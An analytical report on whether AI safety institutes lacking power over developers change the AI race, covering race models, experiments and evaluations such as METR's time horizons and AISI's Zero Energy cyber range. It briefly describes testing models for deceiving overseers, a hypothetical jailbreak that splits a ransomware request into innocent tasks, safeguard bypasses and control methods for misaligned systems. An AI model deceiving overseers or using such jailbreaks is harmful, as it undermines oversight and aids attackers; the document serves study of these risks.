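# Whether AI safety institutions without the power to constrain developers can change the AI race

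## Safety institutions, constraining power and the AI race

An AI safety institution is a body that mainly studies or tests the risks of artificial intelligence. Governments, charities and AI companies run them. They focus largely on frontier models, general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. They test, for example, whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it deceives the people examining it.

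Few AI safety institutions can do much more than report what they find. A developer that learns of a problem with its model a week before launch may fix it, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway, and in most countries that choice belongs to the developer. This is the basis for the claim that safety institutions produce valuable research without changing the competition between developers.

### Who does the work

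The oldest state institute is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its website says that it has over 100 technical staff and that its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are separate from both government and the developers. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter, METR's policy director, describes its main work as building tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to act autonomously or to automate AI research. METR also works on the policies in which companies state when they will tighten security as their models improve. Apollo Research, in London, is best known for testing whether models deceive their overseers.

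Google DeepMind has an internal safety team, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's safety research plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across cognitive tasks. Company safety teams are closer to release decisions than any outsider, but they exist only as long as their employers want them. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable systems.

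Another category is funders, whose safety portfolios are the projects they pay for. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supports safety research at universities and non-profits. A funder can influence which questions other people can afford to work on without testing anything itself. The categories overlap a little, since AISI also gives grants.

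### The state institutes since Bletchley

In April 2023 the British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The United States created its own institute at the same time and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Japan followed in February 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of institutes, although several had not yet founded one.

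In 2025 the British and American institutes and their international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, and said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anybody. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December.

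In October 2026, CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it CAISI throughout, whatever its name was at the time. The new name fits an executive order directing the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

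The centre's position is shaky. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News and dated 8 November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular systems. Some work is still being published. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from 24 November, is a request for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability that a model gives its user, but guidance on testing does not show the public how any particular model performed.

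Both institutes have also moved closer to the head of government. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new British prime minister, dissolved the science department that housed AISI and moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The same office houses an AI Taskforce led by Ollie Ilott, a director general (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Jade Leung is both the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) addressed a letter to Burnham, and Downing Street published it the next day.

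The American move is less settled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, described a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Two former government officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Either could happen, but neither would give CAISI new legal powers.

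### A ladder of constraining power

Constraining power is the ability to make a developer delay, alter or cancel a model against its wishes. Bodies that look alike from outside differ greatly in how much of it they have, and it helps to picture a ladder:

1. Asking for access. The institution requests a model to test, and the developer can refuse.
2. Publishing findings. The institution tells the world what it found, and customers, journalists and legislators may react.
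3. Attaching conditions. The developer may release the model only with a stated repair or safeguard.
4. Delaying. The release waits until the institution has finished its tests or the developer has answered them.
5. Blocking. The institution can keep the model off the market altogether.

An institution can constrain developers only from the third rung up. Below that, it depends on goodwill, embarrassment and the chance that someone more powerful is listening. These can influence a developer considerably, but the developer can choose to withstand them.

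AISI has little power to constrain developers. By February 2026 it had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, and it publishes much of its research. In the spring of 2024, months after the Bletchley summit, many companies had still not given it pre-release access to their most advanced models, and it could not compel them to.

CAISI also asks for access. Reuters describes it as having a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. However, its public reporting has been weak since it stopped publishing its reports on particular models. The ABC News story compares it with the American road-safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and then sets national standards. Of these three tasks, CAISI mainly does the testing. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for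 "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would check on them.

A safety institution's powers are separate from those of the government around it. The US government restricted model releases in 2026, but it used legal tools that belong to other parts of the state. A testing body on the second rung may still matter a great deal if an official on the fifth rung acts on its results.

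The EU's AI Office, a part of the European Commission founded in May 2024, has much more power over developers. The AI Act lets it demand documents, evaluate models itself and seek corrective measures, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover. But a developer does not need the office's approval before each release. The office can act against a product as an inspector would, but this falls short of a release gate, a rule that no model comes out until it has passed a stated test.

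### One flaw, three results

Discussions of whether safety institutions "work" tend not to distinguish between producing research, getting one developer to adopt it, and changing the AI race. A hypothetical case shows how these differ.

Suppose a developer called Larch is ten days from launching a coding model. An outside tester finds that the model refuses to write ransomware when asked plainly, but complies in 70 of 100 attempts when the request is split into a dozen innocent-looking tasks. The tester writes up the method and the success rate. This write-up is a research output. It adds new knowledge that other testers can check, but it does not yet change how dangerous the model is.

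Larch then builds a filter that reads the tasks together. The success rate falls from 70 in 100 to 4 in 100, and the launch slips by eight days. This is uptake, a change that a developer makes because of a safety finding. If Larch's own staff had already found the flaw and scheduled the repair, the outside tester would have provided useful confirmation but caused no uptake.

Meanwhile, Larch's rival, Alder, has a model with the same flaw, but no tester is examining it. Alder launches on time and signs two customers whom Larch had been courting. Larch's users are safer, but the next time its managers consider letting a tester in before launch, the commercial case for it will be the same or slightly weaker. The testing has not changed race dynamics, meaning how rivals' progress affects what each developer gains or loses by taking more care.

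For that to change, Alder, too, would have to gain less from hurrying. Large customers might refuse to buy any model that fails the ransomware test, or a law might require every developer to pass it. The tester might also publish a filter so cheap and quick to install that neither company would lose a day by using it. With such a filter, research could affect the race without any constraining power, by reducing the safety cost, which is the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a model safer.

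### Knowing a danger and being able to stop

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, describes the same problem more generally. His *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) divides safety work into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

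A toy model shows how safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint fit together. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. In an invented example, a developer's frontier is at 6, its safety range ends at 7, and its next model will be at 9. Safety progress might extend the range to 8, and risk evaluation might correctly establish that 9 is still outside it. Unless somebody then holds the model back, the developer will go to 9 despite the evaluation.

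Carlsmith also compares AI development to an expedition through a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, which give off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime has melted. Most safety institutions work on safety progress and risk evaluation rather than capability restraint.

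The separation is not complete, though. Carlsmith counts making safety measures less burdensome as part of safety progress, and Larch's filter could matter to Alder in that way. The essay's examples of capability restraint include laws and enforcement, but also individual developers' caution, boycotts, withdrawn investment and public wariness of AI products. A published finding could contribute to any of these. So an institution without constraining power may still add to restraint if other people apply the pressure.

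Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes restraint by one developer from collective restraint because a developer acting alone can achieve only so much. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", slowing down to spend the time on safety, but only for as long as its lead lasts. A developer can also drop out of the race, but those who remain will still pose the risks it wanted to avoid. In collective restraint, several developers slow down through dealings with one another or with an outside authority such as a government. Even extensive uptake of a safety institution's work at a single company is restraint by one developer.

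### The claim and what would test it

The claim examined here is that these institutions do valuable research and that the AI race goes on as if they did not exist. Either part could be true without the other.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say an actor is racing if its decisions about frontier AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others. They doubted at the time that such a race was under way. The claim requires only a weaker sense of "race", in which developers lose something to their rivals when they take more care, whether or not their main goal is to reach AGI first.

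The number of papers is poor evidence either way for the first half. Better evidence would be a finding that was new to the developer, that other groups could reproduce, and that a company used to repair a model, a government used to prepare for an attack, or researchers used to build a better test. The first half would look weak if outside testers mostly repeated what companies had already found, if their results came too late for anyone to act on, or if their tests did not measure the intended danger.

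The second half is harder to test because it concerns something that did not happen. It gains support if release schedules stay the same whatever the testers find, if a company that waits falls behind one that doesn't, and if companies drop costly safeguards when a rival catches up. It would lose support if several competing developers adopted the same expensive precaution after a finding, without a law requiring it, and kept to it under pressure. It would also lose support if buyers, insurers or investors began to make test results a condition of doing business, or if research made a precaution so cheap that skipping it saved nothing.

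Safety institutions could slow AI development even as it speeds up overall, because money, better chips and national rivalry can accelerate it by more. The overall pace would then hide the institutions' effect. Safety research can also make the race worse, since a company that trusts a new safeguard may decide that it can move faster.

A safety institution's finding that changes no launch this year may persuade a legislature to set conditions on model releases three years later. Whether that counts against the claim that institutions without the power to constrain developers can't change the race depends on how much credit the testers deserve for the law, and on whether three years is soon enough.

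## How competition sets the level of safety, and where research enters

How much a developer can give up for safety depends partly on its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model leaves out nearly everything about real companies, such as customers, laws and reputations, but it is useful because it separates what developers give up for safety from the pressure to skip it. Safety research mostly affects how much they have to give up.

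Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner turns on an AI.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's win. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, while a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

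Enmity need not involve any ill will. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which develops the model further, points out that enmity is also high when a technology is so powerful that losing the race would do serious harm. Two companies on good terms could have a high e if the winner took most of the market.

### Why a small lead buys little safety

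Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because its safety level, s, is also its chance of success. But if it sets s too high, the trailing team can take fewer precautions and overtake it.

To win, the trailing team must choose a safety level below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. Undercutting therefore pays when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to e × s > Δ. The highest safety level at which the trailing team has no reason to undercut is

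s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4. It would do so, because letting the leader win would give it only 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If the leader chose 0.4, the trailing team would have to go below 0.2 to win, for a payoff of just under 0.2, while letting the leader win would give it 0.2. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%.

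Both teams would be better off if the trailing team could make a binding promise not to undercut the leader on safety. The leader would then choose total safety, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the trailing team's from 0.2 to 0.5.

### What cheaper safety changes

In the original model, a unit of safety always costs a unit of performance. To see where research enters, we can add a safety cost, k, and make the score c − k × s. This is an illustrative extension that does not appear in the paper. The trailing team now has to go Δ/k below the leader's safety level to overtake it, and the leader's best choice becomes

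s = Δ / (k × e)

again up to a maximum of 1. Halving k means that researchers have found a way to get the same safety for half the loss of performance.

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Safety cost (k) | Safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Research halves the safety cost | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The lead then shrinks by half | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
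| Enmity halves, with no new research | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |

Research cuts the risk by two-thirds here, but if the trailing team then closes half the gap, the risk returns to its original level. Halving enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the safety cost.

The leader gives up k × s in performance for safety, which always equals Δ/e as long as s is below 1. In the table's first two rows it is 0.4. Competition therefore determines how much performance the leader can give up, and research increases the safety it gets in return. This is one way for both halves of the claim about safety institutions to be true, that the research is valuable and that the race goes on as before.

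The table assumes that both teams get the more efficient safety method. If only the leader had it, the risk would fall to zero. The leader could choose total safety, and the trailing team could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would leave it worse off than the 0.5 it gets if the leader succeeds. Keeping a method private therefore has partly the same effect as a bigger lead.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has a parameter similar to k, called μ (mu). They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. If μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and the risk is lower, so raising μ has the same effect as lowering k. They thought people could do little about μ, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggested directing research towards approaches in which taking risks gains a team little. A funder could do that without any power over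 developers.

Intervening in the race itself means changing e or Δ, or setting a minimum s. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Research can also help if a leader uses it to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares technical discoveries and, in return, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

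A release gate roughly sets a minimum s. If neither team in the starting example may go below 0.7, the leader can choose almost 0.9, because the trailing team can no longer lower s enough to overtake it. But the form of the rule matters. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) uses a preliminary model of two competing firms and finds that a minimum standard can produce the best release date, while a compulsory waiting period can backfire.

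### Knowing how far ahead the others are

Testing bodies look for dangers, but when they publish how capable each developer's models are, they also tell rivals who is ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this information can intensify the race.

With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the model gives a 50% risk of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability, and 67% if all capabilities are public. With μ = 2, where skill counts for more, the risks are 0%, 19% and 23% respectively. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability, but whether public or private knowledge is safer depends on μ and e.

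A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners will help it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. When all teams' capabilities are public, close races are dangerous even between strong teams. More competitors increase the danger because the runner-up is then likely to be closer behind. In the example with μ = 0.5 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%.

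All of this assumes that the highest score wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead set a team's chance of winning at 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where d is its score minus its rival's and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 1, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, and few people would risk a disaster for that. If m is 10, the same advantage gives 73%. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model, in which the higher score always wins and the leader's safety level is Δ/e.

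Public information looks safer in this version. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, it is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, close rivals gain little from cutting corners, and a team that knows it is far behind has less reason to take risks than one that only fears it is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its production of intercontinental missiles without showing how many it had, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The example shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, though it fits the model only loosely because it concerns how many missiles a country built,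 not how carefully it built them.

Decisiveness can also change. In the early days of nuclear research, when nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible, scientists on several sides still published their results on fission. As success began to look likely, secrecy increased and the American project accepted more risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress can make a race more dangerous. Their example, the excitement over language models in 2023, now looks like a poor one.

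An institute that publishes capability scores may therefore affect the race even if it can't block anything. Whether it makes the race safer or more dangerous depends on how much a small lead is worth to AI companies, which no one has measured.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In AI, the second-best developer usually releases its models too. If the loser's precautions also affect the total risk, each team benefits less from its own precautions and so takes fewer of them. The simple formula may therefore be too optimistic.

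### When a safer technology raises the total risk

In the formulas above, making safety easier to achieve never does harm. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show how it could in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a draft marked as preliminary. They model two states racing to use a risky technology, such as AI weapons. Unlike in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each state can wait until it understands the technology better, or use a weaker version that it already understands. A safety advance may then lead a state to stop waiting. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each risk smaller.

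Suppose a developer can release a powerful model with a 20% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance, and it chooses the weaker one. Researchers then reduce the powerful model's risk to 15%. If that leads the developer to release the powerful model instead, the safety improvement has tripled the risk of disaster, from 5% to 15%. If the researchers had reduced the powerful model's risk to 3%, the switch would have lowered the risk from 5% to 3%.

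In the full model, the players learn over time, and a player that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without any risk of disaster. In an example with a fairly low enmity of 0.3, one player starts ahead. If using the most powerful available version carries a risk above about 20%, neither player uses it before reaching the highest level. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it only if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage.

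Research that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore take these players from never using the dangerous version to always using it, and the total risk would jump. After that, any further improvement reduces the total risk, because the players can't use the dangerous version more than they already do.

Bitter rivals are willing to use a dangerous technology early, so making it safer is more likely to help. Rivals who don't much mind losing are more likely to hold back, and a modest safety advance may be just enough to get them to use it. Lower enmity is still better overall, because in the model raising it never reduces the total risk.

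Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the extra use. Researchers could instead work on making a less powerful version safer, so that people choose it over the more powerful one. Stafford and colleagues do not think that safety research on weapons is generally harmful. Their results concern the model's most favourable equilibrium, in which the players coordinate on the lowest-risk strategies available.

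It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI companies. A better safeguard should help at a company that already releases its best model as soon as it can, because that company has little restraint to lose. A company that is holding a model back until its safeguards are good enough could use the same research to release it earlier. That might be reasonable, since the safeguard is meant to make release safe, but it is a problem if the safeguard isn't good enough to justify the earlier release. Outside testers can help even without the power to constrain developers, because they can check whether a safeguard works as well as the developer believes.

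### People and language models in a simulated race

The models assume that players calculate their best move, which real people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online were paired as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2.

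But the winner, and only the winner, could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45% chance of leaving the race with nothing.

The analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' advance predictions, players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and a person's general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices.

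The result about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, one step behind corresponds to a 57% chance of choosing Unsafe, up from 50%.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The rival's last move was a more reliable predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.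 The experiment is better evidence that people match a reckless rival than that they become reckless when they are losing.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) reports tests of seven language models playing the same game, in races with two to five players. The models shared no common strategy. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to a rival's move or to their own position. A model could recall the rules well but track the race poorly, and presenting the same game in a different form could change its choices. The paper limits its conclusions to the models and prompts tested, and it would be unwise to treat language models as stand-ins for people, let alone for companies.

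Neither study shows how AI companies behave. Companies have boards, investors and customers, and some of their staff are paid to raise objections. The human players answered to no one and were playing for a few pounds. The risks they took could harm only themselves, while an AI disaster could also harm rivals and the public.

A more basic limitation is that everyone in the human experiment had a rival. Without a group that played alone for comparison, we can't tell how much of the unsafe play competition caused. The conduct of real companies is better evidence of that, including cases in which they cite their rivals. According to Qi, Anthropic's chief scientist did so in February 2026, when the company dropped a pledge to pause.

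### Does racing undermine safety research itself?

So far, research has affected how much a developer must give up for safety, while competition has affected how much a leader could give up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the two are connected, because racing makes safety research less effective.

Part of their argument builds on Carlsmith's point that knowing about a danger is of little use to a developer that can't stop. They extend this to methods meant to make AI safer directly. AI control methods, for instance, are meant to keep a system from doing harm even if it has bad aims. Most researchers in the field accept that these methods work only up to a certain level of capability, so someone has to be able to stop before that level.

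Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less before models reach any given level of danger. Competition also draws people and AI systems away from safety work and towards improving capabilities or fending off rivals. In the race model, k therefore falls more slowly than it otherwise would.

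Having less time does not necessarily mean doing less safety research, because a developer could assign twice as many researchers for half as long, although some work, such as watching how a system behaves over months of use, is hard to compress. The outcome depends more on whether a developer under pressure would assign the extra researchers, and the pull towards capabilities makes that less likely. Laws and public debate are even harder to speed up than research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that preventing misuse or reaching an agreement between rival states takes time and openness, and racing reduces both.

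The best counterargument, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out themselves, is that safety research needs the most capable models. Results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, and strong systems may also do much of the research. If so, slowing down would delay safety work too, and the extra time would help less than the simple calculation suggests.

People who favour keeping a lead can also appeal to the race model. The leader's safety level is Δ/(k × e), so a careful developer that slows down alone and loses some of its lead will have a lower safety level later. If it falls behind, a less careful developer may make the decisions. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that, when capabilities are public and the race is highly decisive, safety is higher when the gap is wider.

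I think this is a good argument for having a lead, but only if the developer will use it to slow down and make its AI safer. In the model, the leader always does, because it wants its AI to be safe and knows exactly how far ahead it is. A developer that is racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense would try to avoid anything that slowed it down, so its lead would not make its AI any safer.

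Leads are also hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a rival can steal the leading model or train its own on that model's answers. Nor does a lead always make the race safer. According to Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that badly wants to win, and has a decent chance with its less advanced technology, may gamble on using it early. In that case, the total risk can fall when the laggard catches up. If the laggard is too far behind to have much hope, or minds losing less, it waits, and the lead makes the race safer.

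Even if racing does all the damage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, a single actor may have a reason to race. In their example with two rivals, each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An actor therefore does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Their case against racing thus needs the further premise that an actor can influence whether its rival races, through cooperation or deterrence.

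## What the research has produced and what it is worth

The value of safety research is easiest to judge from specific examples. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI can finish on its own. AISI has produced a report on trends in AI capability, a simulated company network called Zero Energy for testing hacking skills, a large study of political persuasion and a free software toolkit called Inspect. These five are among the most prominent outputs from outside testers, so they probably make the field look better than an average sample would.

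There are three tests of an output's value. An output is valid if it measures what its makers intended and another group would get the same result. It is useful if a developer, a government or another researcher acts on it. It has counterfactual value if it would not have existed, or would have come much later, without the institution. Counterfactual value is the hardest to judge, and usually the best anyone can do is ask who else had the staff, access and reason to do the work.

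### How long a task AI can finish

Most AI tests produce a percentage of correct answers, which is hard to relate to anything outside the test. METR compares models with human working time instead. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mainly in software, that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. They timed skilled people on the tasks, ran AI models on the same ones and fitted a curve to each model's results:

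p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", h, is the value of t at which p is 50%.

A hypothetical model with a time horizon of 60 minutes and a b of 0.6 would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks but only 23% of four-hour tasks. It would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. A one-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can rely on the model to finish an hour-long task unsupervised.

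METR found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. This growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. If METR's human testers had all taken twice as long as typical professionals, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real jobs, because they are self-contained and a computer can mark most of them. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks.

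Other testers have found the measure useful. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) applies METR's method to AISI's own hacking tasks and uses METR's results to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. The idea is simple enough that somebody else might have had it, but timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive, and fewer people would trust a developer's measurements of its rivals' models.

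The Trends Report covers two years of tests on more than 30 models. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take an expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The expert effort needed to bypass safeguards differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart, but AISI found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

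AISI also asked people without scientific training to write lab instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions compared with those who had only the internet. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, just over half of the AI group would have succeeded.

One of the report's main estimates, that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, soon went out of date. In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Task length nearly triples in a year at the first rate and grows almost sixfold at the second, so an official who planned around the first estimate would have underestimated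 task length by a factor of two after a year.

The two estimates are roughly comparable. The newer one is for 80% reliability, with a limit on how much text the model could process, but Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying that the older estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. AISI had also described eight months as an upper bound. The older estimate was therefore reasonable, but it was soon out of date.

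Before the Trends Report, AISI had mostly shared its results with the government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The public version doesn't name models or companies. This avoids telling developers exactly how close their rivals are, knowledge that can make a race more dangerous. But it also prevents customers from using the report to choose a safer product, and a careful developer gets no credit.

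Some of the report's data came from METR and other outside groups and would have existed anyway. But its biology studies and its tests of unreleased models would have been much harder for anyone else to do. The AI Security Institute has also kept some of the measurements up to date. On its website, it estimates that leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A government could use this gap to estimate how long it has to prepare once a closed model acquires a dangerous skill.

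### Breaking into Zero Energy

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder cyber ranges, or practice networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, and unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weakness for the model to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review its design.

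In the Zero Energy cyber test, a model starts on a computer that can reach a company's network but has no login details for it. The model must recover the scrambled password, or "hash", of the administrator account that controls the company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

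The result is solid for this network, since twelve successes out of twelve rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 78%. It is less clear how far the result applies to real companies. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's reasons for caution. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network had automatic protection but no security team to notice the attack and respond. One Windows defence was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most organisations use.

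A mistake in the range's router settings also let the model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network, so it could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Real networks contain mistakes too, and a model that finds one is still dangerous, but this one made Zero Energy easier than its designers intended.

The government responded at once. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress had changed the risks for all organisations and urged them to reassess their defences. The effect on OpenAI is harder to see. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, but OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating itself when it launched the model in mid-November. AISI's agreement is useful confirmation of the rating, but it does not show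 that OpenAI acted on AISI's results.

A security company could have built a similar range, but it would also have needed OpenAI's permission to test an unreleased model without safeguards. The range may not stay useful for long, though. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. A test that a model passes every time can't show whether the next model succeeds more often, although it can still show improvements in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

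### How chatbots change minds

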